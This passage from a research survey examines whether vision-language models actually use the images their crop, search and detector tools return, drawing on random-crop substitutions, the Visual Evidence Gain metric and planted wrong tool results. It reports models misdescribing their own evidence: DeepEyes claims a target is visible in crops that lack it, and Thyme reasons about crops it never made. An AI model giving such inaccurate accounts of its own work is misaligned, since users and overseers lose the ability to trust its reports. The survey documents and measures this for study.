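None of the four existing models adjusted its tool calls much to the difficulty of the question. Thyme and CodeV called tools slightly more often on questions they could already answer. Beacon was the most adaptive, at 58.8%, but still called a tool on about three-quarters of the easy questions. Allowing tools changed accuracy by less than one point for the four existing models and by two points for Beacon. Repeated sampling therefore supports Guo and colleagues' finding about averages.

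Tool-Gain and Tool-Harm are harder to interpret because both still include some luck. A model that guesses among four options has a 63% chance of getting at most one answer right in five, and a question with that result is classed as text-hard. If the model then calls a useless tool and guesses again, it will be right a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess counts as a gain. Models that call tools often also score higher on both measures because more of their answers qualify. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions avoids both problems.

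Tools raised DeepEyesV2's average accuracy by 0.8 points, but only because of BabyVision, a set of basic visual puzzles, where it scored 11.4% with tools and 1.4% without. Thyme scored 11.6% there without tools, so the prompt forbidding tools probably disrupted DeepEyesV2. On the other four benchmarks, allowing tools lowered DeepEyesV2's accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. Beacon, by contrast, scored higher with tools on all five benchmarks, including gains of 2.9 points on HR-Bench 4K and 3.7 on TIR-Bench, which is designed for agents that manipulate images.

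### When the answer isn't in the image

The benchmarks so far mostly ask about things the picture shows. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes questions that the picture alone can't answer. In one, the user shows a video game and asks when it comes out on the Nintendo Switch. A model that recognises the game, *Stray*, still needs the release date.

NTEP-8B is based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and has a crop tool, a reverse image search and a text search. The same trained model was tested with all three tools and with none. The first four benchmarks below require outside knowledge, and the last three test perception of fine detail.

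| Benchmark | Questions | Correct without tools | Correct with tools | Tool gains | Tool harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch | 171 | 14.6% | 63.7% | 86 | 2 |
| HR-MMSearch | 305 | 4.3% | 33.4% | 94 | 5 |
| InfoSeek | 500 | 25.6% | 56.8% | 173 | 17 |
| MAT-Search | 150 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 38 | 3 |
| V\* | 191 | 86.9% | 90.6% | 11 | 4 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 500 | 79.4% | 81.2% | 44 | 35 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 500 | 75.8% | 78.4% | 62 | 49 |

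On the search questions, gains outnumber harms by 391 to 27. Long and colleagues ran each condition only once, but that imbalance is too large to be random variation. On the visual questions, the count is 117 to 88, a net improvement of 2.4 points, which is only about twice the shift that chance would typically produce. On V\*, the model cropped about once per question and never searched, while on MMSearch it searched 1.6 times per question and hardly ever cropped.

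Whether a fact is missing depends on the model as well as the image. Without tools, GPT-5 answered 38.0% of the MMSearch questions, while the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 11.1%.

Access to the wrong tools may lower a model's accuracy. In another test, Long and colleagues gave a version of their model only the two search tools on V\*, where web search is of little use. It still made 1.7 calls per question and scored 75.4%. Adding the crop tool raised its score to 85.3% and cut its calls to 1.2. Most of this ten-point improvement may not reflect new information from the crops, because NTEP-8B had scored 86.9% on V\* with no tools. The two tests aren't fully comparable, since their V\* scores with all three tools differ by about five points. Still, the crop tool seems to have partly made up for accuracy the model had lost by searching instead of examining the image.

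### When the model lacks the skill

Sometimes the image contains everything needed, but the model is bad at extracting it, as with counting. *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model a set of tools that included a text reader, an object detector, a depth estimator and a specialised counter. On the counting benchmark FSC-147, the original model's answers were off by an average of 44.7 objects. After training with the tools, the average error was 11.6.

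Most of the improvement came from the counter, which ToolVision-8B called on every FSC-147 question. The counter alone has an average error of 14.8, a third of the original model's, and a model that far behind its tool should normally defer to it. But ToolVision-8B didn't just copy the counter's number, because it did better than the counter alone by much more than the variation between runs.

Some of the improvement may come from the model getting better at counting without the tool, since its training data included FSC-147 images. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates the effect of a crop-and-zoom tool from changes in the model's own ability.

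ToolVision-8B had much less room to improve where the original model was already strong. It called its text reader on 84% of OCRBench questions but scored 85.1%, only 3.2 points higher than the original model. Many of those calls were probably unnecessary, although the tool was well suited to the task.

While preparing their training data, Mao and colleagues also compared one model's answers with and without tools. They took questions that the model answered correctly in at most 8 of 16 attempts without tools, then gave it eight more attempts with tools available. They counted how many questions it solved with a tool just once and how many it solved more than once. For FSC-147, it solved 578 questions more than once and 28 just once. For ArxivQA, which asks about scientific figures, it solved 357 more than once and 1,807 just once. The counting tool helped reliably, whereas a single success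 in eight attempts at a question about a figure could easily be a lucky guess.

### Leading models

Most of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models could gain either more or less from tools. They perceive images better without tools, which should make tools less necessary, but they may also use tools better.

*VisualNeedle* (2026) tests two commercial models on finding details in crowded images. With a crop tool, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 14.3% to 31.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16.3% to 56.0%. The two models started from nearly the same score, but Gemini gained more than twice as much, so the benefit depends on how well a model uses the tool as well as on what it can see without one. Cropping adds no outside knowledge, so a tool can help a great deal even when the answer is in the picture. The contrast with V\* is partly because NTEP-8B had little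 room to improve there.

Few studies compare newer models with and without tools. *VRIQ* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on visual puzzles, but its comparison with and without image tools uses OpenAI's older o3.

Longer tasks require tools, but tools alone aren't enough to solve them. *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents 209 tasks that combine image inspection with web search, image search or code. In one, an agent has to match a floor in a photograph to a product, look up its specifications and calculate the cost of covering a room. Su and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on the candidate tasks with its tools disabled and discarded any it solved. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether agents can use tools, but a poor measure of how often they need them.

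The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 27.3% of the tasks and averaged 6.7 rounds of tool calls. GPT-5.1 solved 23.0% and averaged 17.1 rounds. More calls didn't ensure better results, partly because in many failures the model misidentified something in the image before searching, then looked up information about the wrong thing.

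## Does the image a tool returns affect the answer?

Comparing scores with and without a tool doesn't show whether the model used the image the tool returned. A model might crop a street sign, ignore the crop and answer from the original photograph, and its trajectory would look much like that of a model that read the crop. Researchers therefore change the returned image and check whether the answer changes. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang et al.) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind, which tested six open models that crop and zoom.

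### Three routes to an answer

Wang and colleagues start from a causal diagram with three routes to the answer. The model can answer directly from the original image and the question. It can also select a region to crop and use what the returned image shows. Finally, the tool call itself can influence the answer, regardless of what it returns. For example, a model that writes that it will zoom in to confirm the glove is rubber may become more confident in "rubber" before it receives any crop. Guo and colleagues' finding that DeepEyesV2 kept most of its advantage on two benchmarks when its tool results were blank is consistent with this third route.

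Three interventions separate the routes:

- *Remove the tool.* The model gets a plain instruction to reason step by step, with the same weights and settings.
- *Replace every crop.* The model calls its tool as usual, but each call returns a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same photograph. The model can react to what it receives, for example by trying again.
- *Replace one crop.* Everything up to and including the call stays fixed, and only the returned picture differs.

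Wang and colleagues tried random crops, black images and visual noise as substitutes for the image a tool returns. A random crop is the best of these because it looks like an ordinary result.

### Replacing every crop

The table shows accuracy on the 191 questions of V\*, where each model could make up to 12 calls per question.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Calls per question, real / random | Reached the call limit with random crops |
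|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 / 6.5 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 / 6.5 | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 / 9.1 | 84.8% |

DeepEyes scored as well with irrelevant crops as with its own, and on the other four benchmarks its score changed by at most 1.6 points. A stable score can hide changes in individual answers that cancel out, but in a similar test on V\*, reported in *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that random crops changed only 5.2% of DeepEyes' answers.

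Thyme's score was just as stable, but Thyme called a tool on only about one question in ten, so there were few crops to replace. The result shows that Thyme's overall accuracy doesn't depend on crops, but it gives almost no evidence about how Thyme uses a crop when it has one.

An earlier experiment also showed little dependence on crops. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), replacing the crops with noise lowered accuracy on V\* by 0.52 points, or one question in 191, according to the summary in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*. Corrupting the model's reasoning text lowered it by 13 points.

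By contrast, accuracy fell sharply for Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models, and it did so again when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with new random crops. Over three runs, Mini-o3 scored between 22.5% and 24.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 28.8% and 36.1%.

### Is the collapse displacement?

These models still had the original photograph in their context, and each can answer more than 80% of the questions from it. Their drop to 24% or 30% therefore looks like a case of the tool displacing their own perception.

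The trajectories complicate this reading, because the models often flagged that something was wrong. When Mini-o3 was asked to name the material of a glove and received an unrelated crop, it wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove and tried another box. Retrying is sensible after one bad crop, but in this test every later crop was random too, so it couldn't work. Many trajectories used up all 12 calls, and any that ended without an answer counted as wrong.

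Wang and colleagues therefore reran the test with a forced answer. When a model reached the limit, they told it that it had no calls left and had to answer immediately. They compared the resulting accuracy with accuracy on real crops. Accuracy without the tool is a more informative baseline for displacement, because losing useful crops should remove only the accuracy those crops had added.

| Model | Real crops | No tool | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | Shortfall from no tool |
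|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 82.0% | 38.2% | 69.6% | 12.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 84.2% | 30.4% | 73.0% | 11.2 points |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 82.3% | 23.6% | 36.6% | 45.7 points |

Running out of turns explains about two-thirds of the drop for the Qwen3-VL models but only a fifth of Mini-o3's. The loss of helpful crops explains another four to seven points. The final column shows the rest of the drop, which comes from questions the models could have answered by ignoring the crops.

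Displacement is one explanation for that remainder. Alternatively, a dozen irrelevant pictures in the context may distract a model, or an abrupt order to answer may be unlike anything in its training. The results with black images help to narrow this down. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with them even without a forced answer, about twice its score with random crops. In the glove example, it apologised for a technical problem with the image display and answered from the original photograph. So it can fall back on its own perception, but does so much more readily when the tool has obviously failed. Mini-o3 scored only 13.6% with black images. Its behaviour is closer to full displacement, although it keeps searching for evidence rather than simply accepting what the tool returns.

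Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reframe*, avoided endless retries by fixing a single crop call, choosing what it returned, and then requiring an answer. The original image stayed in view throughout. They trained their own model, also called Reframe, to rely on its crops, partly by removing the original image during some of the training.

| Model, on V\* | No tool | Crop of the target | Random crop | Blank image |
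|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 81.2% | 84.8% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 75.4% | 82.7% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| Thyme | 79.1% | 86.9% | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| DeepEyesV2 | 83.8% | 85.9% | 72.8% | 78.5% |
| Reframe | 87.4% | 96.9% | 85.9% | 88.5% |

Thyme's score rises by almost eight points with a good crop and doesn't fall with a bad one. Since Thyme can use a crop well, its stability in Wang and colleagues' test came from rarely calling the tool. DeepEyes is less responsive, but it still answered seven more questions correctly when the crop was guaranteed to show the target.

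DeepEyesV2 shows the clearest sign of an image tool displacing a model's own perception. With one irrelevant crop, it scored 11 points lower than with no tool, or 21 fewer correct answers out of 191, even though the whole photograph was still available. The same happened to a 9-billion-parameter model that Yuan and colleagues trained for comparison, which fell from 85.3% without tools to 72.3% with a random crop.

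Yuan and colleagues summarise these results in a score for "observation dependence". It is the share of errors made with uninformative images that disappear when the model gets the right crop:

$$\text{Dependence} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{target}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(A_{\text{random}} + A_{\text{blank}})}{100 - \tfrac{1}{2}(A_{\text{random}} + A_{\text{blank}})}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy in per cent. DeepEyes scores 19, Thyme 34, DeepEyesV2 42 and Reframe 76. A high score isn't necessarily good, because a model can earn it by benefiting from good crops or by suffering from bad ones. DeepEyesV2 outscores Thyme mainly because bad crops hurt it. Reframe's higher score comes mostly from the benefit of good crops, which makes it the best evidence that a model can depend heavily on its crops and still recover when they are useless.

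### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing every crop changes everything that follows, so it can't show what any single crop contributed. For this, Wang and colleagues pause the model just before a call and measure how strongly it favours the correct option. They add the marker that opens an answer and read the probability the model gives to each option letter. The model's lead, $g$, is the probability of the correct option $Y^{\ast}$ minus that of the strongest wrong one, given the context $C$:

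$$g(C) = P(Y^{\ast} \mid C) - \max_{k \neq Y^{\ast}} P(k \mid C)$$

They then let the call go ahead and measure the lead again, once after the real crop and once after a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is how much more the lead grows with the real crop than with the random one. If $g_{i-1}$ is the lead before call $i$, then:

$$\text{VEG}_i = (g_i^{\text{real}} - g_{i-1}) - (g_i^{\text{random}} - g_{i-1}) = g_i^{\text{real}} - g_i^{\text{random}}$$

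Both crops follow the same call, so the subtraction removes any boost from making the call. Each value is an average over three random crops.

Suppose a model has to choose the colour of a bag, and the right answer is red. Before the call, it gives red a probability of 0.50 and brown 0.40, a lead of 0.10. After the real crop, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, a lead of 0.75. After a random crop, they are 0.60 and 0.30, a lead of 0.30. The lead grew by 0.65 with the real crop and by 0.20 with the random one, so the VEG is the difference, 0.45. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the real crop's effect would be the full 0.65.

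Wang and colleagues measured VEG on V\* for three models:

| Model | Change in lead, real crop | Change in lead, random crop | Mean VEG | Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero | Mean VEG when the lead was 0.95 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | +0.412 | +0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | +0.113 | +0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.200 | +0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 0.55 |

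DeepEyes became much more confident in the right answer after a tool call, but 87% of the increase also occurred with an irrelevant crop. Part of the increase may be an artefact of measuring the model's preference when it was about to call a tool rather than answer. This would inflate the increase equally with either crop, so it would not affect the VEG.

A VEG near zero can mean that the model did not use the crop, or that it was already confident and had no room to improve. Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when its lead was already above 0.95, and those crops had almost no effect, while the remaining crops had a very large effect. Mini-o3 seldom had such a lead and often benefited a little from its crops. About a third of its calls shifted the lead by more than 0.1 in either direction.

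VEG can also be negative. It averaged −0.20 in trajectories where Qwen3-VL-8B's final answer was wrong, which means the real crops left the model further from the correct answer than random crops would have. There were fewer than 20 such trajectories, but the same pattern appeared on HR-Bench 4K, where the average was −0.15. A real crop can mislead a model if it shows the wrong object or cuts off something important.

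The measure captures only the model's immediate preference after a crop, and the model may reason further before it answers. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models rarely provide in this form. Wang and colleagues adapted it to VisualProbe's open-ended questions by measuring the likelihood of the correct answer's words. DeepEyes' crops again typically had little effect, but individual results varied so widely that the size of the effects on VisualProbe is uncertain.

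### Which trajectories carry the gain

Wang and colleagues use VEG to sort trajectories into four groups:

- *No call.* The model answered without using the tool.
- *Calling without looking.* The model's lead was above 0.95 before its first call, or none of its crops had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- *Looking without planning.* At least one crop helped, but the model kept calling after its lead had passed 0.95, or it reached the call limit.
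- *Calibrated.* All other trajectories, in which a crop helped and the model stopped in good time.

They then calculated how much each group added to the difference in accuracy between having the tool and not having it. The results for V\* are:

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Gain from calibrated group | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
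| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +7.6 | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +3.3 | +5.5 |

A fifth of the trajectories account for the entire gain for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 45% account for three-fifths of the gain for Mini-o3. Wang and colleagues call this the illusion of visual tool use because the overall improvement, though real, makes crops seem generally helpful when most of them don't help. They suspect the cause is training that rewards only correct answers, but they haven't tested this.

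The groups are small, and a gain of 3.3 points on V\* is about six questions. HR-Bench 4K gives firmer support because it has 800 questions. On that benchmark, the calibrated group made up 10.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B's trajectories and accounted for 4.4 points of its 5.0-point gain. For Mini-o3, the group made up 42.8% of trajectories and accounted for 3.4 points of a 4.8-point gain.

The cut-off values matter little for most models. Wang and colleagues varied the threshold for counting a crop as helpful from 0.005 to 0.05, and the threshold for counting a model as already confident from 0.80 to 0.99. Qwen3-VL-8B's calibrated group contributed between 7.4 and 7.8 points across these settings. Mini-o3 was more sensitive to the cut-offs. With the confidence threshold at 0.80, its calibrated group shrank to a third of trajectories and contributed only 2.0 of the 5.5 points.

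The group definitions are a bigger concern than the thresholds. VEG measures movement towards the *correct* answer, so a trajectory can be classed as calibrated only if a real crop favoured that answer more than a random crop did. A group selected this way should show higher accuracy with the tool, so part of the concentration comes from the definition itself.

The name "calling without looking" also covers too much. A model that already had high confidence in its answer may have processed the crop and found that it supported that answer. The call was then unnecessary, but this doesn't show that the model ignored the image. The rule also includes trajectories whose only crop had a strongly negative VEG, even though such a crop affected the model by misleading it. These trajectories are probably a minority of the group, since only about 15 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 181 first calls lowered its lead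 by more than 0.05 compared with a random crop.

One independent check supports the "calling without looking" label. The eventual answer already appeared in the reasoning before the first tool call in about 58% of trajectories with that label, compared with 28% of calibrated ones.

All of this concerns crop-and-zoom in open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest how to extend the method to expert tools, for instance by replacing a text reader's output with text from another part of the image, but they make no claim about the result.

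### Models that never receive the crop

If many crops have no effect, a model might do just as well without ever receiving one. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* tests this with a method called TextCall. The model writes its reasoning and cropping code as usual, but gets back only a short notice that the image output was skipped. TextCall withholds the images during training as well as testing, which avoids a weakness of the experiments above: a model trained with returned images may do badly without them simply because it was not trained for their absence.

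The study trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 of DeepEyesV2's training examples, with either real crops or placeholders. On V\*, the model trained with real crops scored 78.5% and the one trained with placeholders scored 78.0%, a difference of one question. Averaged over six benchmarks, the placeholder model scored higher, at 71.2% compared with 69.8%. It also answered V\* questions faster, averaging 2.9 seconds rather than 4.1.

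The study attributes the benefit of tool use to the text a model writes, before the crop arrives, about where to look and what to look for. To check this, its researchers gave another model, Gemini 3 Flash, 1,000 of the training questions. It answered 51.2% correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the crop, 73.1% with the preceding text and code, and 79.4% with both. So the text helped about as much as the crop. But the model that wrote the text could see the full photograph, so the text may already have described the answer. Adding the crop to the text also raised accuracy by 6.3 points, so the crop wasn't entirely redundant.

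The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering directly with no tool and no extra training, scored 80.6% on V\* and averaged 73.9% on the same six benchmarks. Both trained versions did worse. They beat the original model only when it had to use the tool loop, where it averaged 60.8%. The experiment therefore shows that returned images weren't needed to learn the tool-use format on these tasks. It can't show that the advantage of tools comes from text, because tools gave no overall advantage in this set-up.

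The study covers one base model, one training set and one run. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the version with real crops stopped calling tools, while the placeholder version, which had never seen a crop, still called them at an average rate of 75%.

Newer models may depend more on the images that tools return. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B with the original image always available. It compared contexts that contained earlier crop images with contexts that contained only the details of those crops, and varied how much the crops were enlarged. It concludes that both the presence and the scale of the images matter. Reframe's gain of more than nine points from a crop of the target supports this. Whether the returned image matters thus depends on the model, its training and how often the task needs detail that the first view lacks.

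### Crops that show the right thing

Other researchers ask whether the trajectory is *faithful*, meaning that the visible steps reflect the real basis of the answer. Their definitions differ, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

To check where the model looked, Hou and colleagues show GPT-4o each crop with the question and ask whether the crop clearly shows anything the question mentions. They count a trajectory as faithful if at least one crop passes. On V\*, 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers came from faithful trajectories, as did 43% of Pixel Reasoner's.

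They then trained their own model, CodeV, with one reward for a correct answer and another for crops that contain useful evidence. The table gives the percentage of all questions each model answered correctly and, after the slash, the percentage it answered correctly with at least one relevant crop.

| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 84.8 / 68.0 | 76.1 / 33.5 | 71.3 / 13.3 |
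| DeepEyes | 84.8 / 49.7 | 73.1 / 24.7 | 69.1 / 6.7 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6 / 34.1 | 70.1 / 20.1 | 68.5 / 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 / 7.0 | 76.8 / 1.0 | 71.2 / 1.2 |

CodeV crops the right region more often than the other models, but it is no more accurate than DeepEyes on V\*. On HR-Bench 8K, every model got most of its correct answers without any crop that GPT-4o judged relevant. GPT-4o may have missed some tiny targets, but this conclusion would change only if it had missed a great many.

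Even when a crop is relevant, the model may not have used it, so Hou and colleagues also masked CodeV's crops, replaced them with noise or random crops, or removed them. Depending on the change, CodeV's reasoning differed in 79 to 90% of cases and its next action in 24 to 51%, but its answer in only 8 to 10%. For DeepEyes, the reasoning changed in at most 6% of cases. Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its crops, which is true of its reasoning and next actions. Its answers mostly stayed the same because it switched to another line of reasoning, often answering directly. This is a good fallback and the opposite of displacement, but it also means that most answers didn't depend on the crops.

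*FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has the model check its own crops. After each call, the same model receives only the question and the crop, and judges whether the crop helps. The system adds this judgment and a short reason to the main reasoning. If the judgment is negative, it discards the crop, which saves computation and removes a possible distraction. During training, the reward for using tools rises with the share of calls that ran successfully and proved helpful.

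Their measure, the tool faithfulness ratio, starts from correct answers whose trajectories contain a returned image. It is the share of these in which a separate, much larger model finds at least one image helpful. Discarding bad crops raises the ratio automatically, because trajectories with only bad crops drop out of the count. The fairer figures keep every crop:

| Version of FaithEyes (7B) | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Mean accuracy on all three |
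|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7% | 76.2% | 53.1% | 79.4% |
| No verdicts in the context | 78.8% | 57.0% | 15.7% | 77.8% |
| No reward for helpful crops | 75.5% | 40.8% | 9.8% | 78.1% |
| Neither | 72.2% | 33.5% | 4.6% | 76.1% |

Both parts of the method greatly improve where the model looks. A version based on Qwen3-VL-8B does better still, with 91.6%, 81.6% and 70.8%. Accuracy changes much less. Without either part, the ratio on HR-Bench 8K falls from 53.1% to 4.6%, but mean accuracy falls by only 3.3 points. The model can evidently answer most of these questions correctly with or without a helpful crop.

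The FaithEyes experiments show that a positive verdict shifts the model's attention towards the helpful image, though text still received far more attention than any image. Wang, Xing and colleagues warn that this shift isn't evidence that the answer strongly depends on the helpful image. The experiments don't replace crops to see whether answers change.

### What the model writes about the crop

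A model's own description of a crop may not be reliable evidence of what it saw. Zhao and colleagues tested such descriptions on V\* by replacing the first crop with one known to contain the target or one known not to, then checking what the model wrote next.

| Model | Denied seeing a target that was there | Claimed to see a target that wasn't there |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
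| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTWI | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes describes almost every crop as showing the target, whether or not it does, so these descriptions are not evidence that the target is there. The same description from Pixel Reasoner is weak evidence, since it is only 1.7 times as likely when the target is present as when it is absent. CodeV rarely describes a crop as showing the target, but when it does, the description is strong evidence. Its descriptions of the target as missing are very weak evidence that the target is absent. FaithTWI, which Zhao and colleagues trained on questions where a crop makes a difference, shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can describe its crops accurately.

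The errors also occur with crops the models choose themselves. DeepEyes reported the target as present in 94.1% of its crops that missed it, and CodeV reported it as absent in 84.1% of its crops that contained it.

CodeV usually crops the right place, as its training rewarded it for doing, but then writes that the target isn't there. It still answers most questions correctly, so despite its high faithfulness score, its answers often can't be based on its descriptions of the crops. DeepEyes instead writes descriptions that match its answers but not the picture.

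### What a user can infer from a crop

The most dependable benefit of a visible crop is that the user can check the answer against it, whether or not the model used the crop. Suppose a user asks which bus route a sign shows, and the model crops the image and then answers "42". If the crop clearly shows a sign with 42 on it, the user has good evidence that the answer is right.

The crop doesn't show how the model arrived at 42. The model may have read the number in the original photograph before the call and cropped out of habit. If the crop shows a tree, the answer must have come from somewhere else, such as the original image, another crop or a guess. It could still be correct, as DeepEyes' answers usually are when its crops miss the target, but the trajectory doesn't support it.

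Checking a crop means opening it, not just reading the model's description, and confirming that it exists. Hou and colleagues found that Thyme often reasoned about a "cropped image" without having run any code to produce one.

A user who needs to know whether the crop affected the answer has to test it. Asking the question several times without the tool shows whether the model needed it. Developers who control the tool can also return a crop from elsewhere in the photograph, as Wang and colleagues did. If the answer stays the same, the original crop probably wasn't decisive. A different answer shows that the crop mattered, but not whether the real crop informed the model or the substitute misled it. Comparing both answers with the model's answer without a tool helps to show which happened.

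Expert tools give the user less to check. For example, a text reader that returns "42" provides no picture to inspect, so the user can verify the result only by going back to the original photograph.

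## What models do when a tool is wrong

Researchers test how VLMs respond to wrong tool results in two ways. Some collect natural errors, which a real detector or text reader makes in ordinary use. Others plant errors by writing a false result and presenting it to the model as the tool's output. Natural errors show what a working agent faces, but someone has to judge afterwards whether each result was wrong. When researchers plant an error, they know the result is wrong and can vary how it reaches the model.

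The most direct measure of misplaced trust is the commission-error rate. It covers only cases where the model had the right answer and the tool then gave a wrong result, and it is the share of those cases in which the model changed to a wrong answer:

$$\text{Commission-error rate} = \Pr(\text{final answer wrong} \mid \text{first answer right, tool wrong})$$

A low rate isn't always good. A model that ignores its tools has a rate of zero, but it also gets no help from them when its own answer is wrong.

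### Natural errors

Liu and colleagues looked for natural errors in an agent built on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The agent had a text reader, two object detectors, a depth estimator, a tool that outlines objects and a crop tool. It made 15,782 calls on five benchmarks, including V\* and both versions of HR-Bench. Right before and after each call, the researchers had the model pick an option letter based on everything in its context so far. These answers were only measurements and did not affect the agent's later work.

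The forced answer went from wrong to right in 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong in 9.9%. In the other 78.3%, it stayed right or stayed wrong. A forced answer measures only a call's immediate effect, so a detector call that helps the agent choose a better crop later counts as no change.

To find out how many losses came from wrong results, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 calls and had a VLM judge check each result against the image. The judge classified 802 results as checkable. In 309 of these, the result was wrong and the agent's answer before the call was right. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 cases, a commission-error rate of 13.9%, and kept its right answer in the rest.

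This figure is rough. Liu and colleagues ran the judge twice, and on 35% of the tool calls the two runs disagreed about whether the result was checkable or correct. They also give no matching figure for correct results, so it is unclear how many of the 43 switches happened because the result was wrong. The agent's average accuracy on the five benchmarks was 70.8%. If it had the right answer before a similar share of its calls, then tool results of all kinds overturned about 14% of its right answers, the same rate as for wrong results alone. Either the agent lost many right answers for reasons other than accepting false results, or the judge's labels were too noisy to show a difference.

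In reported cases, medical agents sometimes follow a faulty tool and sometimes work around it. *Meissa* (2026), which describes an agent for medical images, reports a pattern in which false positives from tools override a correct visual judgement. It also shows the agent locating a fracture by eye after two tools had failed. The trained agent in *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026) sometimes overrode misleading tool output. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) warns that its chest X-ray agent may pass on a tool's wrong evidence, and leaves open whether the agent can detect such errors.

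### A false report about a visible object

Liu and colleagues also planted errors, using photographs from Visual Genome, a dataset whose annotations list the objects in each picture. For objects that were present, they replaced the detector's output with a written message saying either that the detector had found the object with high confidence or that it had found nothing. They then asked the model whether the object was visible and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". In a second version, they used a sceptical prompt to instruct the model to distrust tool output that contradicted what it could see.

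| Prompt | Mean probability of "yes" after a true report | After a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Sceptical | 0.991 | 0.461 |

The experiment had no condition without a report, so it doesn't show how large a drop the false report caused. The 0.993 doesn't measure the model's own perception, because the message had told it the answer. Some of the objects may have been small or partly hidden, and the model might have been unsure about those even without the false report.

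Without the baseline, it is also hard to tell whether the drop was reasonable. Suppose the model would have given an object a 0.95 chance of being visible, or odds of 19 to 1, without the detector's report. A fall to 0.142, or odds of about 1 to 6, is justified only if the detector is about 115 times as likely to report nothing when the object is absent as when it is present. It would have to miss fewer than one visible object in a hundred. If the model had started at 0.60, a detector that missed one in nine could justify a fall to 0.142. With an ordinary detector, then, falling that far would be over-reliance if the model started at 0.95, but might be sensible if it started at 0.60.

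The test of the sceptical prompt has a similar gap. Every object was present, so a prompt that made the model ignore the detector entirely would have looked like an improvement. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the prompt also makes the model reject correct reports that an object is absent.

### Wrong measurements of a room

In *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning*, Kocour, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a recent commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with and without tool output. The model answered questions about distances, sizes, directions and numbers of objects, using 32 frames from a video of a room. In the tool-output condition, it also received a text list of each object's position and dimensions in metres. A 3D detector returns the same kind of result, though the model didn't request this list through a tool call.

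A correct object list raised accuracy from 68.6% to 94.8%. Kocour and colleagues then altered the list entry for an object the question was about and left the rest correct. In the prompt, they warned the model that the list could miss objects, contain extra ones or split one into several, and told it to check the list against the frames. They did not specifically warn it about wrong sizes.

The test of how often Gemini followed the altered entry used errors that push the answer in a known direction, such as doubling an object's dimensions when the question asks for its size. Gemini's answer was closer to the answer implied by the altered list than to that implied by the true list 66.4% of the time. When Gemini had only the video, this happened 21.5% of the time, so the altered list accounts for about 45 percentage points. The smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the altered list 88.8% of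 the time. These aren't commission-error rates, because they include questions that the model would have got wrong from the video.

The next table shows how many points of accuracy Gemini 3.8 Flash lost compared with a fully correct list.

| Change to the list | Numerical questions | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Object missing | 29.3 | 6.2 |
| Object listed twice | 11.6 | 1.1 |
| Object doubled in size | 45.7 | 2.1 |
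| Object moved by 1 metre | 18.6 | 10.4 |
| No list at all | 36.4 | 15.9 |

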